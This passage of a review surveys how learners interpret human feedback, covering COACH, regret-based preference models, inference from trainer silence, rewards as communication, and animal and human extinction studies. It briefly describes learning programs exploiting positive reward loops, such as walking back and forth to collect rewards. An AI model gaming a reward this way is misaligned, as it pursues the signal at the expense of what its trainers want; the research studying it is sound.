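*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn directly from images. The resulting algorithm, Deep COACH, learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in the video game Minecraft. Training took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. Most of the feedback was criticism early in training, and the trainers had almost stopped commenting by the end.

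This looks like the tapering that the advantage predicts, but it is weak evidence about people in general. Both trainers were on the research team and knew how the algorithm worked. They also gave less feedback over time to Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER.

In the same experiments, the original COACH sometimes settled so firmly on one action that no amount of feedback could change it. Arumugam and colleagues dealt with this by rewarding the policy for keeping the probabilities of different actions fairly close. A learner whose trainer changes the criterion needs this even more, because it will have to abandon actions that used to earn praise.

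Deep COACH also stores past feedback and learns from it repeatedly. This saves the trainer work, but it brings back some of the problem that COACH avoids. The algorithm corrects for changes in how often the learner would take an action, but not for changes in what the feedback meant. In the table of advantages, the beginner and the expert both make half-turns 10% of the time, so Deep COACH would replay the beginner's +2.7 to the expert at full strength, although the trainer would now give −4.5. The researchers saw brief lapses after the program replayed stored experience. They attributed these to neural networks forgetting old skills while learning new ones, and did not test whether outdated praise contributed.

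More recent live ratings leave the question open. The short comparison windows used by Ji and Chen would partly correct for policy-dependent feedback. If a person rates two clips a few seconds apart, the learner's policy has hardly changed. If the clips also start from similar situations, then $V$ is about the same for both, and subtracting one rating from the other removes it:

$$(Q_1 - V) - (Q_2 - V) = Q_1 - Q_2.$$

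In all three games, training on these comparisons worked better than predicting the ratings directly when the feedback came from the 15 raters with the highest cognitive-test scores. With all 50 raters, it did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Policy-dependent feedback would explain the improvement with the top raters, but so would a worsening mood. Ji and Chen did not test COACH.

Bahrpeyma's 2026 review of such methods classifies COACH as guidance for the policy rather than a kind of reward. It suggests that any signal measured against the learner's current ability is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward, including signals that a program generates for itself, such as a bonus for finding something new. Bahrpeyma considers it an open question whether treating such signals as rewards makes learning unstable. The review also interprets the virtual-dog experiment as showing that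 trainers reward improvement over current behaviour, but the ratings in the steady group do not support so strong a conclusion.

### Comparing behaviour with the best possible

Another family of models compares behaviour with the best the learner could have done. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies people's choices between two short clips. Suppose the learner loses one point per step, and each clip shows two steps. The learner walks towards the goal in one clip and away from it in the other. Both clips score −2, so a model that counts only the points predicts that people will have no preference.

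In a model based on regret, each clip is scored by how much worse it is than ideal behaviour. The clip in which the learner walked towards the goal has a regret of zero. The other has a regret of 4, because the learner wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. If negative regret replaces the total score in the usual formula for comparisons, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is about 98%. Earlier work by Knox and others had found that regret predicted people's choices better than the total score did.

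For a single action, regret is the negative of the optimal advantage, the advantage measured against the best possible policy. Since that policy never changes, neither does the optimal advantage. In the dog example, it is always −5 for a half-turn, because a full circle is worth 10. The optimal advantage is never positive, so it can't explain why most people who had seen a bad dog gave an alright one a positive rating. It is better suited to choices between two clips, where only the difference matters.

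Many systems that learn from comparisons treat the resulting scores as rewards and try to maximize their sum. Knox and colleagues show that this is harmless if the scores are exactly the optimal advantage. The best action in every situation then scores zero and all others score less, so the best behaviour does not change. Learning can also be faster, because the immediate score is enough to identify the best action.

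The danger comes from small errors in the scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, so the data don't determine where zero should be. If the scores along some loop add up to more than zero, the learner can collect points forever by never finishing, like the simulated bicycle that rode in circles. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the learner scores higher by finishing, even in a task that should continue. In 75 of the 1,080 runs that Knox and colleagues did on small grids, treating the scores as rewards gave different results from treating them as advantages. The sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75.

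*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids this error by training the policy directly on people's choices, without learning a reward. It can do this because it expresses an action's advantage in terms of the probability that the policy assigns to the action.

Later work reintroduced the learner's own behaviour. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) points out that clips often come from policies of very different quality, and that treating them all as the work of an ideal policy distorts learning. Its method therefore takes into account which policy produced each clip. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to language models. They define regret as

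$$V^{*}(s) - Q^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $V^{*}$ is the value of ideal behaviour and $\mu$ is the policy that produced the text. The idea is that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning partly by how they expect it to continue.

This can reverse the prediction of the advantage model. Suppose a trainer rates a dog halfway through a circle. From there, an expert completes the circle 90% of the time and a beginner 10% of the time. A dog that stops has made a half-turn. With the earlier values, the unfinished circle is worth 9.5 from the expert and 5.5 from the beginner, so the regret is 0.5 for the expert and 4.5 for the beginner. The expert therefore gets the better rating for the same movement, whereas it got the worse rating in the earlier table, where the half-turn was a finished attempt. Both models could be right if people judge unfinished attempts by how they are likely to end and finished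 ones against what the learner usually does.

Kim and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and on datasets of human preferences. These gains show that their model is useful for training, but they are only indirect evidence about how people judge. The virtual-dog experiment provides more direct evidence against expected continuation as the whole explanation. Participants rated the first step before seeing the rest of the walk. If they had judged it mainly by what that dog usually did next, the dog with the bad record should have received the lowest ratings, but it received the highest.

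## Inferring why reward was withdrawn and what the trainer finally wants

A trainer may stop praising a dog's half-turns because they are now no better than its usual turn, or because the trainer has lost interest. The dog should turn further in the first case and carry on as before in the second, so it needs to know why the praise stopped. If the trainer wants something more, the dog also has to work out what that is.

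### Six reasons for a missing reward

Suppose a dog that has earned food for 40 half-turns gets nothing for the next ten. At least six things could have happened:

- The trainer is distracted or tired.
- The trainer only ever wanted a half-turn, is satisfied that the dog has learned it, and sees no need to keep paying for it.
- The trainer is deliberately rewarding half-turns less often, so that the dog gets used to working without food. This is called thinning.
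- The trainer has raised the criterion. (A trainer whose standard has drifted upwards looks the same to the dog.)
- The trainer was rewarding half-turns by mistake, perhaps after misreading the instructions, and has noticed.
- The trainer has a new goal, such as a bow.

To learn more about which of these is true, the dog can make a better attempt, such as a bigger turn, or do a different trick that the trainer has always rewarded, such as sitting. Repeating the half-turn right away won't help, but the dog can try it again later.

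| Cause | Does a better attempt earn a reward? | Do all rewards stop? | Does the old behaviour earn a reward again later? | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention or fatigue | Rarely | Yes, or nearly | Yes, once the trainer is paying attention | Carry on and ignore the silence |
| Satisfaction | Only if there is still room to improve | Only for tricks the dog has mastered | Sometimes, especially after a lapse | Carry on |
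| Thinning | No more often than the old behaviour | No, but they become rarer | Yes, now and then | Carry on |
| Raised criterion | Yes | No | Not unless the trainer lowers the criterion | Go further in the same direction |
| Corrected mistake | No | No | No | Drop the behaviour and disregard its rewards |
| New goal | No | No | Only if the old goal returns | Try something different, but remember the old behaviour |

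Sitting is the easiest way for the dog to test whether the trainer is attentive, because it already knows how to sit. If an attentive trainer rewards 90% of sits and a tired one rewards 20%, three rewarded sits in a row multiply the odds that the trainer is attentive by about 91. The dog can then try a three-quarter turn to find out whether the trainer now requires more for a reward.

Confusing satisfaction with thinning does no harm, since the dog should carry on in both cases. Confusing either of them with a raised criterion is a serious error, because a dog that carries on when it should turn further never learns the full circle, and one that turns further when the trainer was satisfied undoes finished work. The last two causes are hard to tell apart from feedback alone, but the 40 rewards are some evidence. Nobody makes 40 careless slips in a row, so a mistake would have to be a lasting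 misunderstanding.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, designed a program for trainers who lose focus or leave. Their simulated trainers skip some responses at random, give others up to two steps late, and may stop for good partway through. The program learns to predict the trainer's approval and the task's own score separately, and chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two. The weight on approval shrinks towards zero as training goes on. In a maze and a taxi game, earlier methods did worse when feedback ended, while the combined program still learned well. However, the weight shrinks at the same pace whatever the reason for the silence, and the program needs a task score to learn from once feedback stops, which is not available to a dog learning to circle.

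### Learning what silence means

Trainers differ in when they choose to give no feedback. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked volunteers, some from dog-training groups, to teach a cartoon dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places around the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

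In 93 of the 227 training sessions, trainers usually responded to both right and wrong moves. In 125, they usually rewarded right moves and ignored wrong ones, so silence was a sign of a mistake. In six, they usually responded to wrong moves and ignored right ones, and in three they seldom responded to either. But paid online workers who trained the same dog usually responded to both kinds of move in 85% of sessions.

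Loftin and colleagues describe these habits with three numbers. A trainer misjudges a move with probability $\varepsilon$, stays silent after a move they think is right with probability $\mu^+$, and stays silent after one they think is wrong with probability $\mu^-$. The chance of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-,$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-.$$

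A trainer who mainly gives rewards might have $\mu^+ = 0.1$, $\mu^- = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. This trainer is silent after 14% of right moves and 86% of wrong ones, so each silence divides the odds that the move was right by about six. With a trainer who mainly punishes, each silence multiplies those odds by about six. If $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are equal, silence carries no information. A reward multiplies the odds by 19 with all three trainers, because that factor depends only on $\varepsilon$.

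Strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL) updates its beliefs in this way, but a designer has to supply the trainer's habits in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers them. It guesses which moves are right, works out which habits would best explain the trainer's silences if the guess were correct, uses those habits to improve the guess, and repeats. In each situation it settles on the move $a$ with the highest value of

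$$\alpha\,(n_a^{+} - n_a^{-}) + \beta\, n_a^{0},$$

where $n_a^{+}$, $n_a^{-}$ and $n_a^{0}$ count the rewards, punishments and silences that followed the move. The weight $\alpha$ is positive. The weight $\beta$ is negative if this trainer's silences tend to follow wrong moves and positive if they tend to follow right ones.

In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that averaged rewards and punishments as scores of +1 and −1. SABL's lead probably came from treating feedback as evidence about which move was right, and perhaps also from counting only the last response to each move, which let trainers correct a slip. It can't have come from learning from silence, because the researchers had set SABL to ignore silence. In the second study, which did test learning from silence, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50%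 of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, though only 26 people finished training at least one dog.

Experiments with simulated trainers show how much a wrong assumption slows the learner. The learner had to identify which of 192 possible behaviours the trainer wanted on a 15-by-15 grid. The table gives the average number of steps this took.

| Learner | Trainer responds to both | Trainer mainly rewards | Trainer mainly punishes |
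|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| SABL, ignores silence | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL, silence means wrong | 67 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| SABL, silence means right | 66 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubles the time the learner needs with the two quieter trainers, but it still learns. Interpreting silence as the opposite of what the trainer means usually prevents it from learning at all. I-SABL avoids both problems without being told anything about the trainer.

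Even so, both algorithms assume that the right move and the trainer's habits stay the same, so a raised criterion misleads them. Suppose SABL is correctly told that the dog's trainer mainly gives rewards. After 40 rewarded half-turns, SABL needs about 65 silences before it rates a half-turn no higher than an untried turn, even more than the averaging learner's 40. I-SABL may do worse. If its only data are half-turns that drew 40 rewards and then 40 silences, it can explain them either as 40 mistaken rewards or as the work of a trainer who ignores half of all correct turns. The second is far more likely under its model, so it wrongly treats a raised criterion as thinning.

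In the first study, the volunteer trainers kept to one strategy in about 85% of sessions. The most common change, in 7% of sessions, was from mainly giving rewards to responding to both correct and incorrect moves. One participant described rewarding every correct response at first, then only random ones as the dog improved. Another tolerated mistakes while the dog was "new" and punished them later. Loftin and colleagues point out that silence then changes from a sign of a mistake to a neutral or even a good sign, and that their model would need to be extended to track this change.

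In their data, volunteers gave the wrong response about 8.5% of the time when they responded, and online workers about 3.4%. At those rates, errors alone would very rarely produce ten missed rewards in a row, although these figures don't include silences from inattention.

### Checking whether the trainer is still watching

A satisfied trainer should speak up if the dog's performance slips, but one who has left the room won't. A learner could therefore try to tell the two apart by doing something worse and seeing whether the feedback returns. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, ran a similar experiment in which 79 people trained programs to play Tetris. The programs used TAMER, which predicts the trainer's approval.

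In one group, the program always made the move it rated highest. In another, it made worse moves whenever the trainer gave feedback less often. A third group controlled for bad play in general. Each program in that group played worse at times set by a different trainer's feedback, so the timing did not depend on how often its own trainer gave feedback.

Across all trainers, the groups did not differ reliably in how often they gave feedback. A second analysis covered only trainers whose programs had learned to play reasonably well, since a lapse is hard to notice in a program that always plays badly. Among these, trainers whose programs reacted to silence gave somewhat more feedback than those whose programs always played their best. But this comparison was between 10 people and 16, chosen after the fact, and the difference fell just short of the usual standard of significance. The test also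 hurt performance, since in the full sample, programs that always made their best move ended up playing better than those in either of the other groups.

The amount of feedback is also a poor sign of whether a person means to teach. In another experiment, Knox and colleagues told 27 people that the program was learning from them and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave about the same amount of feedback, and programs trained on each group's feedback played about equally well.

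### A shrinking region around a fixed goal

Once the dog knows that the trainer has raised the criterion, it has to work out what the trainer finally wants. This is easiest when the goal stays the same and the trainer only becomes stricter about how close the learner must get to it, as in the hidden-circle experiment.

Suppose a trainer wants a dog to stand 80 inches along a wall. At first, any position within 40 inches of that spot earns food. The trainer reduces this distance to 20 inches, then 10, and finally 5. The dog starts from the near end of the wall and tries 45, 65 and 72 inches. Each position earns food at first and later stops earning it.

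A learner that averages rewards has one reward and one refusal for each of three positions, so it rates them all at 50%. These averages give it no reason to move further along the wall. If it instead aims for the average of the rewarded positions, it goes to about 61 inches, which stopped earning food when the radius fell to 10.

A learner that models the shrinking region can use every judgment. If it knows the radius at each stage, a reward at 45 inches means that the goal is within 40 inches of 45, or somewhere between 5 and 85. When 45 stops earning food at a radius of 20, the goal must be more than 20 inches away from it. The remaining range shrinks as follows:

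| Radius | Positions that earn food | What happens | Where the goal can still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 to 120 | 45 earns food | 5 to 85 |
| 20 | 60 to 100 | 45 fails, 65 earns food | 65 to 85 |
| 10 | 70 to 90 | 65 fails, 72 earns food | 75 to 82 |
| 5 | 75 to 85 | 72 fails | 77 to 82 |

Six judgments narrow the goal to a five-inch range whose midpoint is half an inch from the true goal, although the dog has never been past 72 inches. The early rewards and the later refusals never conflict. The first position was rewarded because it was within 40 inches of the goal, which is still true, and the later refusal shows that it is not within 20.

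The averaging learner would earn food at every stage by standing at 80, but it has no reason to go there. Shaping usually starts with a learner that is well short of the goal, so its early successes all lie on one side and their average falls short of 80. If the dog's attempts fell evenly on both sides of the goal, the rewarded positions would average about 80 and the method would work.

A real learner seldom knows the radius. It can still use the fact that the radius never grows. If position $y$ fails, and position $x$ earns food at the same stage or a later one, then $x$ must be closer to the goal $g$:

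$$|x - g| \le r_{\text{later}} \le r_{\text{earlier}} < |y - g|.$$

The goal therefore lies on $x$'s side of the halfway point between them. If 45 fails and 65 then earns food, the goal must be beyond 55. If 65 fails and 72 earns food, it must be beyond 68.5. These attempts set no upper limit, so the dog also needs to overshoot. If it fails at 95 with a radius of 10 and then earns food at 72, the goal must be below 83.5.

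Trainers also make errors, so a learner shouldn't rule out a goal because of a single judgment. If 5% of judgments are wrong, a judgment that contradicts one possible goal and fits another multiplies the odds in favor of the second by 19. A single mistake has little effect once the learner has a few more judgments.

### When the goal itself moves

The method fails if the trainer moves the goal. Suppose the radius is 10 and the trainer now wants the dog to stand at 50 inches instead of 80. Standing at 45 inches then earns food again. A region that only shrinks can't account for this, because the earlier refusal implies that the goal is more than 20 inches from 45, while the new reward implies that it is within 10.

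A learner that assumes the trainer never makes errors has no possible goal left, so it can at least detect that something is wrong. A learner that allows for errors treats the first reward at 45 as a mistake and keeps searching near 80. If the trainer had made each of the earlier judgments ten times, 20 of them would contradict a goal of 50: the ten refusals at 45 and the ten rewards at 72. The learner would need 20 new judgments against 80 just to consider the two goals equally likely. As with the averaging learner, thorough training before the change makes the learner slower to accept it. Change-point detection would help by letting the learner set the old judgments aside.

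A goal that moves steadily in one direction is harder to detect, because it may produce no contradiction. Suppose a trainer always rewards positions within 10 inches of a target, but moves the target from 45 to 65, then to 80 and then to 90. The dog's attempts at 45, 65 and 72 would succeed and fail in the same order as before. But this trainer now wants 90 and may soon want more, like the mother who gradually teaches her child to shout.

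One early attempt at 80 would distinguish the two trainers. It earns food at every stage if the region is shrinking around 80, but nothing in the first two stages if the target is moving. A bold attempt early in training is therefore more useful than its low chance of success suggests. A dog that gets food for happening to make a full circle on the first day has learned that the trainer may already be rewarding the final behavior.

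### Rewards as messages

SABL and the shrinking-region learner use rewards as evidence about what the trainer wants, whereas standard reinforcement learning maximizes them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested which kind of learner people seem to have in mind when they teach.

The test uses rewards that a learner can exploit. Suppose an owner gives a dog a biscuit for each step along a garden path towards the house. A dog that wants to know what the owner means learns to walk to the house, but one that wants as many biscuits as possible learns to walk part of the way, go back and start again, since entering the house ends the supply. Ho and colleagues call a loop that yields a net reward a positive reward cycle. A trainer who thought of rewards as payment would avoid creating one.

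In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single moves by different virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid, responding to each with anything from a mild shock to treats. The correct route led up the left side and along the top to the house, and the other four tiles were garden. Thirty-six of them created at least one loop with a net positive reward, even by their own estimates of what a dog would put up with for a reward. On a scale where the best reward was 1, a six-step loop through the garden gave an average total of 1.2, including the punishments along the way.

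Fifteen people followed the expected pattern of rewarding correct moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded dogs for staying on the path, even when the dogs walked away from the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first step, a form of shaping. But each move came from a different dog, so nobody could raise the criterion for reward.

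Two further experiments, in which one dog improved according to a script, bear directly on why a reward fades. People gave smaller rewards for correct steps over the days, even though the steps were just as correct. In the longer experiment, with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven straight days. The reward for a correct step was still about 0.43 on the twelfth day, a little below the value of "Good dog!", and the total reward for the garden loop was no longer reliably above zero.

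*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on part of this work, describes some of the trainers as trying to "wean" the dog off rewards. Evidently, trainers also taper their rewards when they have no further demands. A learner that took every smaller reward to mean that the trainer had raised the criterion would often be wrong.

The final experiments paired 540 people with programs that learned from their feedback. Some programs treated feedback as a sign of which actions were correct, while others tried to maximize it. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the first kind reliably learned to go into the house. The second kind walked back and forth collecting rewards. Their trainers could see this but did not cut the rewards for steps along the path any more than other trainers did. The results were similar when the learner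 appeared as a small boy instead of a dog.

These experiments are good evidence that people don't design rewards for a learner that maximizes them, but weaker evidence that people choose rewards to convey information. A trainer who can't work out how to break a loop would also leave it in place, and Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such loops by mistake. A simple fix did exist, since simulated trainers who rewarded only arrival at the house and punished wrong moves could teach every kind of program.

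People who are punished also look for meaning in the punishment. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. Mott and Solomon (2025) asked participants to predict how others would behave after a punishment aimed at either their actions or their character. When the recipients were wrong about which kind they had received, participants based their predictions on what the recipients believed.

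The same response can even mean opposite things. Ho and colleagues cite older studies in which people took praise as a good sign when the teacher didn't know their ability, but as a bad sign when the teacher did. They interpreted criticism the opposite way. A pupil who thinks like this may take it as a compliment when a teacher stops praising easy work, which is close to correct if the teacher has raised the criterion.

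### The risk of assuming a teacher

If trainers choose their feedback to inform the learner, the learner could infer more by asking why the trainer chose this response over another. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) examined what happens when a learner reasons this way about a person who isn't teaching.

Their example is a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and tries to infer whether walking on grass is allowed. A literal person just takes a good route, so if grass is allowed, they are equally likely to use the grass or the pavement. A pedagogic person, who is trying to teach, would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts out considering it equally likely that grass is allowed or forbidden, then sees someone use the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it concludes that grass is forbidden with a probability of two thirds.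 If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person was just walking.

Milli and Dragan prove that one of the two possible mistakes is never worse than the other. Let $U$ be how well a person and a learner do at a goal they share. Its first subscript shows whether the person is literal ($L$) or pedagogic ($P$), and its second shows which of the two the learner assumes. Then

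$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}.$$

The first and last steps hold because each learner responds optimally to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because Milli and Dragan define a pedagogic person as someone who does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal person would. A literal learner paired with a pedagogic person therefore never does worse than a pedagogic learner paired with a literal person.

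They also tested the idea on recorded demonstrations by 60 people, who moved through grids with coloured tiles that could be safe or dangerous. The experimenters had told some of them that another person would learn from their route. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic learner did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal learner did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic learner even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was too small to be reliable.

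This is partly because people don't all teach when asked to. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations, this mixture lowered the pedagogic learner's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal learner's. The mixture doesn't explain the whole result, so the participants must also have departed from the model in other ways.

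A learner with a more accurate model of its trainer doesn't necessarily infer the trainer's goal better. Milli and Dragan give an example with two possible goals and nine observed signals, three of them ambiguous. The first model predicts the full set of signals four times better than the second because it is more accurate about how often the clear signals occur. But it treats the ambiguous signal as uninformative, while the second model correctly links that signal more strongly to one of the goals. The second model therefore gives a higher probability to the true goals, about 0.15 compared with 0.13, despite predicting the signals worse. A learner could likewise predict very well when its trainer will stay silent and still be poor at working out what the trainer wants.

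The findings on rewards and on demonstrations are compatible. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, the programs that people taught successfully treated a reward as "correct" and a punishment as "incorrect". They did not assume the trainer had picked the most informative response available, so they were closer to Milli and Dragan's literal learner than to their pedagogic one.

Neither set of experiments involved a trainer who raised the criterion, and the proof may not cover such a trainer, because its middle step requires that teaching never harms a literal learner. Shaping can harm a literal learner, for example by lowering its estimate of the trainer's reliability. For such a learner, assuming that a shaping trainer has a fixed standard could be the worse mistake.

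## What happens to behaviour when reward stops

A dog may correctly conclude that its trainer now wants a bigger turn and still fail to make one. The trainer can't reward a three-quarter turn until the dog makes one, and a dog that has earned food for 40 half-turns has had little reason to try turning further. Withholding the food makes the dog's behaviour more varied, which gives the trainer something better to reward. But withholding it also weakens what the dog has already learned, including movements that the bigger turn requires.

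### More varied attempts

When the dog's turns averaged 90 degrees with a standard deviation of 30, only about one in 740 reached 180 degrees. If the standard deviation doubles and the average stays the same, about one in 15 turns reaches 180 degrees.

Antonitis showed in 1951 that ending a reward can make behaviour more varied in this way. In his experiment, described by Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, rats left a feeding compartment, poked their noses into a slot 50 centimetres long, and went back for food. They could poke anywhere along the slot, but their pokes settled into a narrower range while the food kept coming. The pokes spread out when the food stopped, narrowed again when Antonitis restored it, and spread again when he withdrew it.

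Benavides and colleagues ran a similar test with six rats and a row of five levers, of which only the middle one produced milk. They measured the spread of presses by

$$U = -\sum p \log_2 p,$$

where $p$ is the share of presses on each lever. $U$ is 0 if a rat uses one lever only and about 2.3 if it uses all five equally. A rat that makes 90% of its presses on the middle lever, and divides the rest evenly, scores about 0.7. If the middle lever's share falls to 50%, the score rises to 2. The rats scored between 0.1 and 1.3 during training and between 1.1 and 2 after the milk stopped. Even then, they generally pressed the middle lever most, so they were searching around the old behaviour and had not abandoned it. Some of the extra spread may have come from the surroundings, because the experimenters also moved the rats to a chamber with a different smell and different lights.

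The rats also pressed less. During training they had pressed the middle lever 3 to 20 times a minute, but by the sixth session without milk most pressed it less than once every two minutes. Fewer attempts limit how much the variation helps. In the dog example, each attempt is about 50 times as likely to be a half-circle once the dog's turns become more varied, but if the dog also makes a fiftieth as many attempts, the trainer sees no more half-circles per hour than before. A trainer therefore has to reward a good variant before the dog stops trying.

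People also vary their behaviour when reward stops. Kinloch, Foster and McEwan (2009), in *Extinction-Induced Variability in Human Behavior*, gave 11 adults points for pressing a space bar if they had waited long enough since the last press. Five had a series of required waits, mostly increasing, such as 5, 10 and then 20 seconds. The other six had only one required wait. When the points stopped, everyone's waits varied more than at the end of training, and two people waited more than 200 seconds between presses.

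The people who had met several requirements varied more than the others, and the same thing happened when 12 new participants had to draw rectangles at the right pace. A history of changing criteria may encourage a wider search. But people with a single requirement had earned points for a smaller share of their responses, in three cases for only 1–3%, so some may hardly have noticed when the points stopped. In a third experiment, where points depended on the size of the rectangle, both groups earned points easily and their history made no clear difference. The timing of the rectangles, which had never affected the points, also became more variable.

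### Can reward teach variation?

Page and Neuringer proposed in 1985 that reward can strengthen variation directly, as it strengthens force or speed. Their pigeons pecked two keys in sequences of eight. In one condition, they got food only if a sequence differed from each of the previous five. In another, they got food at a similar rate whether or not they varied their sequences. The pigeons varied much more when food depended on it, and most researchers accepted that the food had rewarded variation itself.

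Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, offer a different explanation, based on extinction. A rule that rewards only new sequences also withholds food for recent ones. The bird repeats a sequence that has just worked, gets no food, varies its behaviour as animals do in extinction, and earns food for one of the variants, which then stops working too. In the comparison condition, a bird can keep repeating one sequence and still be fed occasionally, so that condition controls for how often food arrives but not for the extinction of repetition.

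Animals usually meet a requirement more exactly as food gets closer, but when the requirement is to vary, they become more repetitive. Rats tended to start a new sequence on the lever that had ended a successful one, and to switch levers after a failure, as expected from the cycle of reward and extinction.

Some results are harder for this account to explain. In one session, a pigeon met the five-sequence rule every time, so failure could not have made it vary. Nergaard and Holth reply that extinction could have made the bird vary its sequences earlier, after which it followed a routine. Other pigeons did learn to rotate through a few sequences, though theirs were only four pecks long. Kinloch and colleagues also mention a study that rewarded people for varying their key presses. When the feedback stopped, their sequences became less varied, whereas extinction usually makes behaviour more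 varied.

The criticism of the comparison condition is sound, but reward may still teach variation. In shaping, behaviour should become more varied just after the trainer raises the criterion, whether reward teaches variation or extinction alone produces it. The predictions differ for a dog whose criterion has been raised many times. If reward teaches variation, the dog should habitually try new things, but if variation comes only from extinction, it should go back to repeating itself as soon as the food returns.

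### The extinction burst

Just after reward stops, a behaviour may briefly become more forceful or frequent, which psychologists call an extinction burst. For example, a traveller whose words a local doesn't understand may repeat them more loudly. These bursts would be useful in shaping whenever the trainer wants the same behaviour done more forcefully or more often.

*Response-force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion* (Alessandri and Lattal, 2025) looked for bursts in 15 students who pressed a sensor with the left thumb. The researchers measured how hard each student could press and set that student's standard at 80% of that force. Students earned a point, worth one euro cent, for each second in which their force entered a required range. For five students, this range began at 100–125% of the standard and fell in three steps to 50–65%. Another five had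 the high range throughout, and the last five had the low range throughout. After 12 to 20 minutes of training, the points stopped for five minutes.

Presses in the required range became less frequent for all but three people, and force became more variable. Whether there was a burst depended on the measure. In all three groups, people's hardest presses in the first minute without points tended to be harder than those in the last minute of training. But only five of the 15 ever exceeded their hardest training press, excluding the first two minutes of training. Average force rose in the first minute without points for four of the five students with a constant low range, and for three of the five whose range had fallen. Alessandri and Lattal found no systematic burst and suggest that the peaks may just reflect the greater variability. If force follows a bell curve, the highest of 60 presses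 is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, so doubling the spread produces a much higher peak even when the average stays the same.

The groups differed most clearly in the direction their pressing changed. All five students whose requirement had fallen began making more presses below 50% of the standard, lower than any range that had earned them points. During training, these students had stopped earning points whenever the range moved down, and had earned them again by pressing more gently. Alessandri and Lattal suggest that a missing point had become a cue to press less hard. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because the students who had to press hard throughout made fewer of these weak presses.

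The experiment eased this criterion but did not test raising it. A learner whose trainer has repeatedly asked for more might search upwards in the same way.

### Return of earlier behaviour

Extinction also brings back old behaviour. *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* (Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues, 2025) defines resurgence as an increase in a suppressed behaviour when conditions worsen for a newer behaviour that has been earning rewards. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) distinguishes this from spontaneous recovery, in which an extinguished behaviour returns after time away.

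*Extinction-Induced Resurgence* (Epstein, 1985) describes a direct test with six pigeons. Each bird earned food by pecking one of two keys. Then the food stopped, and the pecking died out. Epstein next rewarded a different behaviour, such as turning or raising a wing, 20 times. When those rewards stopped too, the new behaviour faded within about three minutes, and every bird went back to pecking the key that had earned it food. The six birds together pecked the other key only once, so they weren't trying things at random.

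Two older experiments come closer to a raised criterion. In 1934, Hull trained rats to run 20 feet for food, and then 40 feet. When the food stopped, they tended to halt at the 20-foot mark. Epstein notes that Hull reported no statistics, and that some rats had stopped halfway even before the food ended. *On Justin P. Carey's Reinstatement of Previously Learned Responses* (Lattal and Wacker, 2015) reprints a summary of the other experiment, a 1951 study by Carey. Six rats first earned 1,500 pellets for single presses of a bar, then another 1,500 for double presses, as Carey shortened the permitted gap between the two presses from five minutes to a quarter of a second. Over 15 days without food, the rats went from fast double presses back to single ones.

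Six other rats learned the double presses first. When the food reward stopped, they began with single presses, returned to fast doubles for a while around the sixth day, and then drifted back to singles. Their behaviour therefore depended most on recent training at first, and later more on which response was simpler.

How a trainer moves between behaviours may also affect which one returns first. Sumner (2020) taught four behaviours one after another. When each was extinguished before the next was taught, they returned newest first. Otherwise they returned in the order they were learned. Shaping falls between these two procedures, because the old behaviour stops earning rewards while the learner is still acquiring the new one.

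Resurgence can also occur when rewards continue but become less frequent. *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding* (2025) cites clinical research in which old behaviour returned in as many as 76% of cases where therapists made this change. Shahan and colleagues report that rats relapse less if, during treatment, the new behaviour is rewarded in some sessions and not in others.

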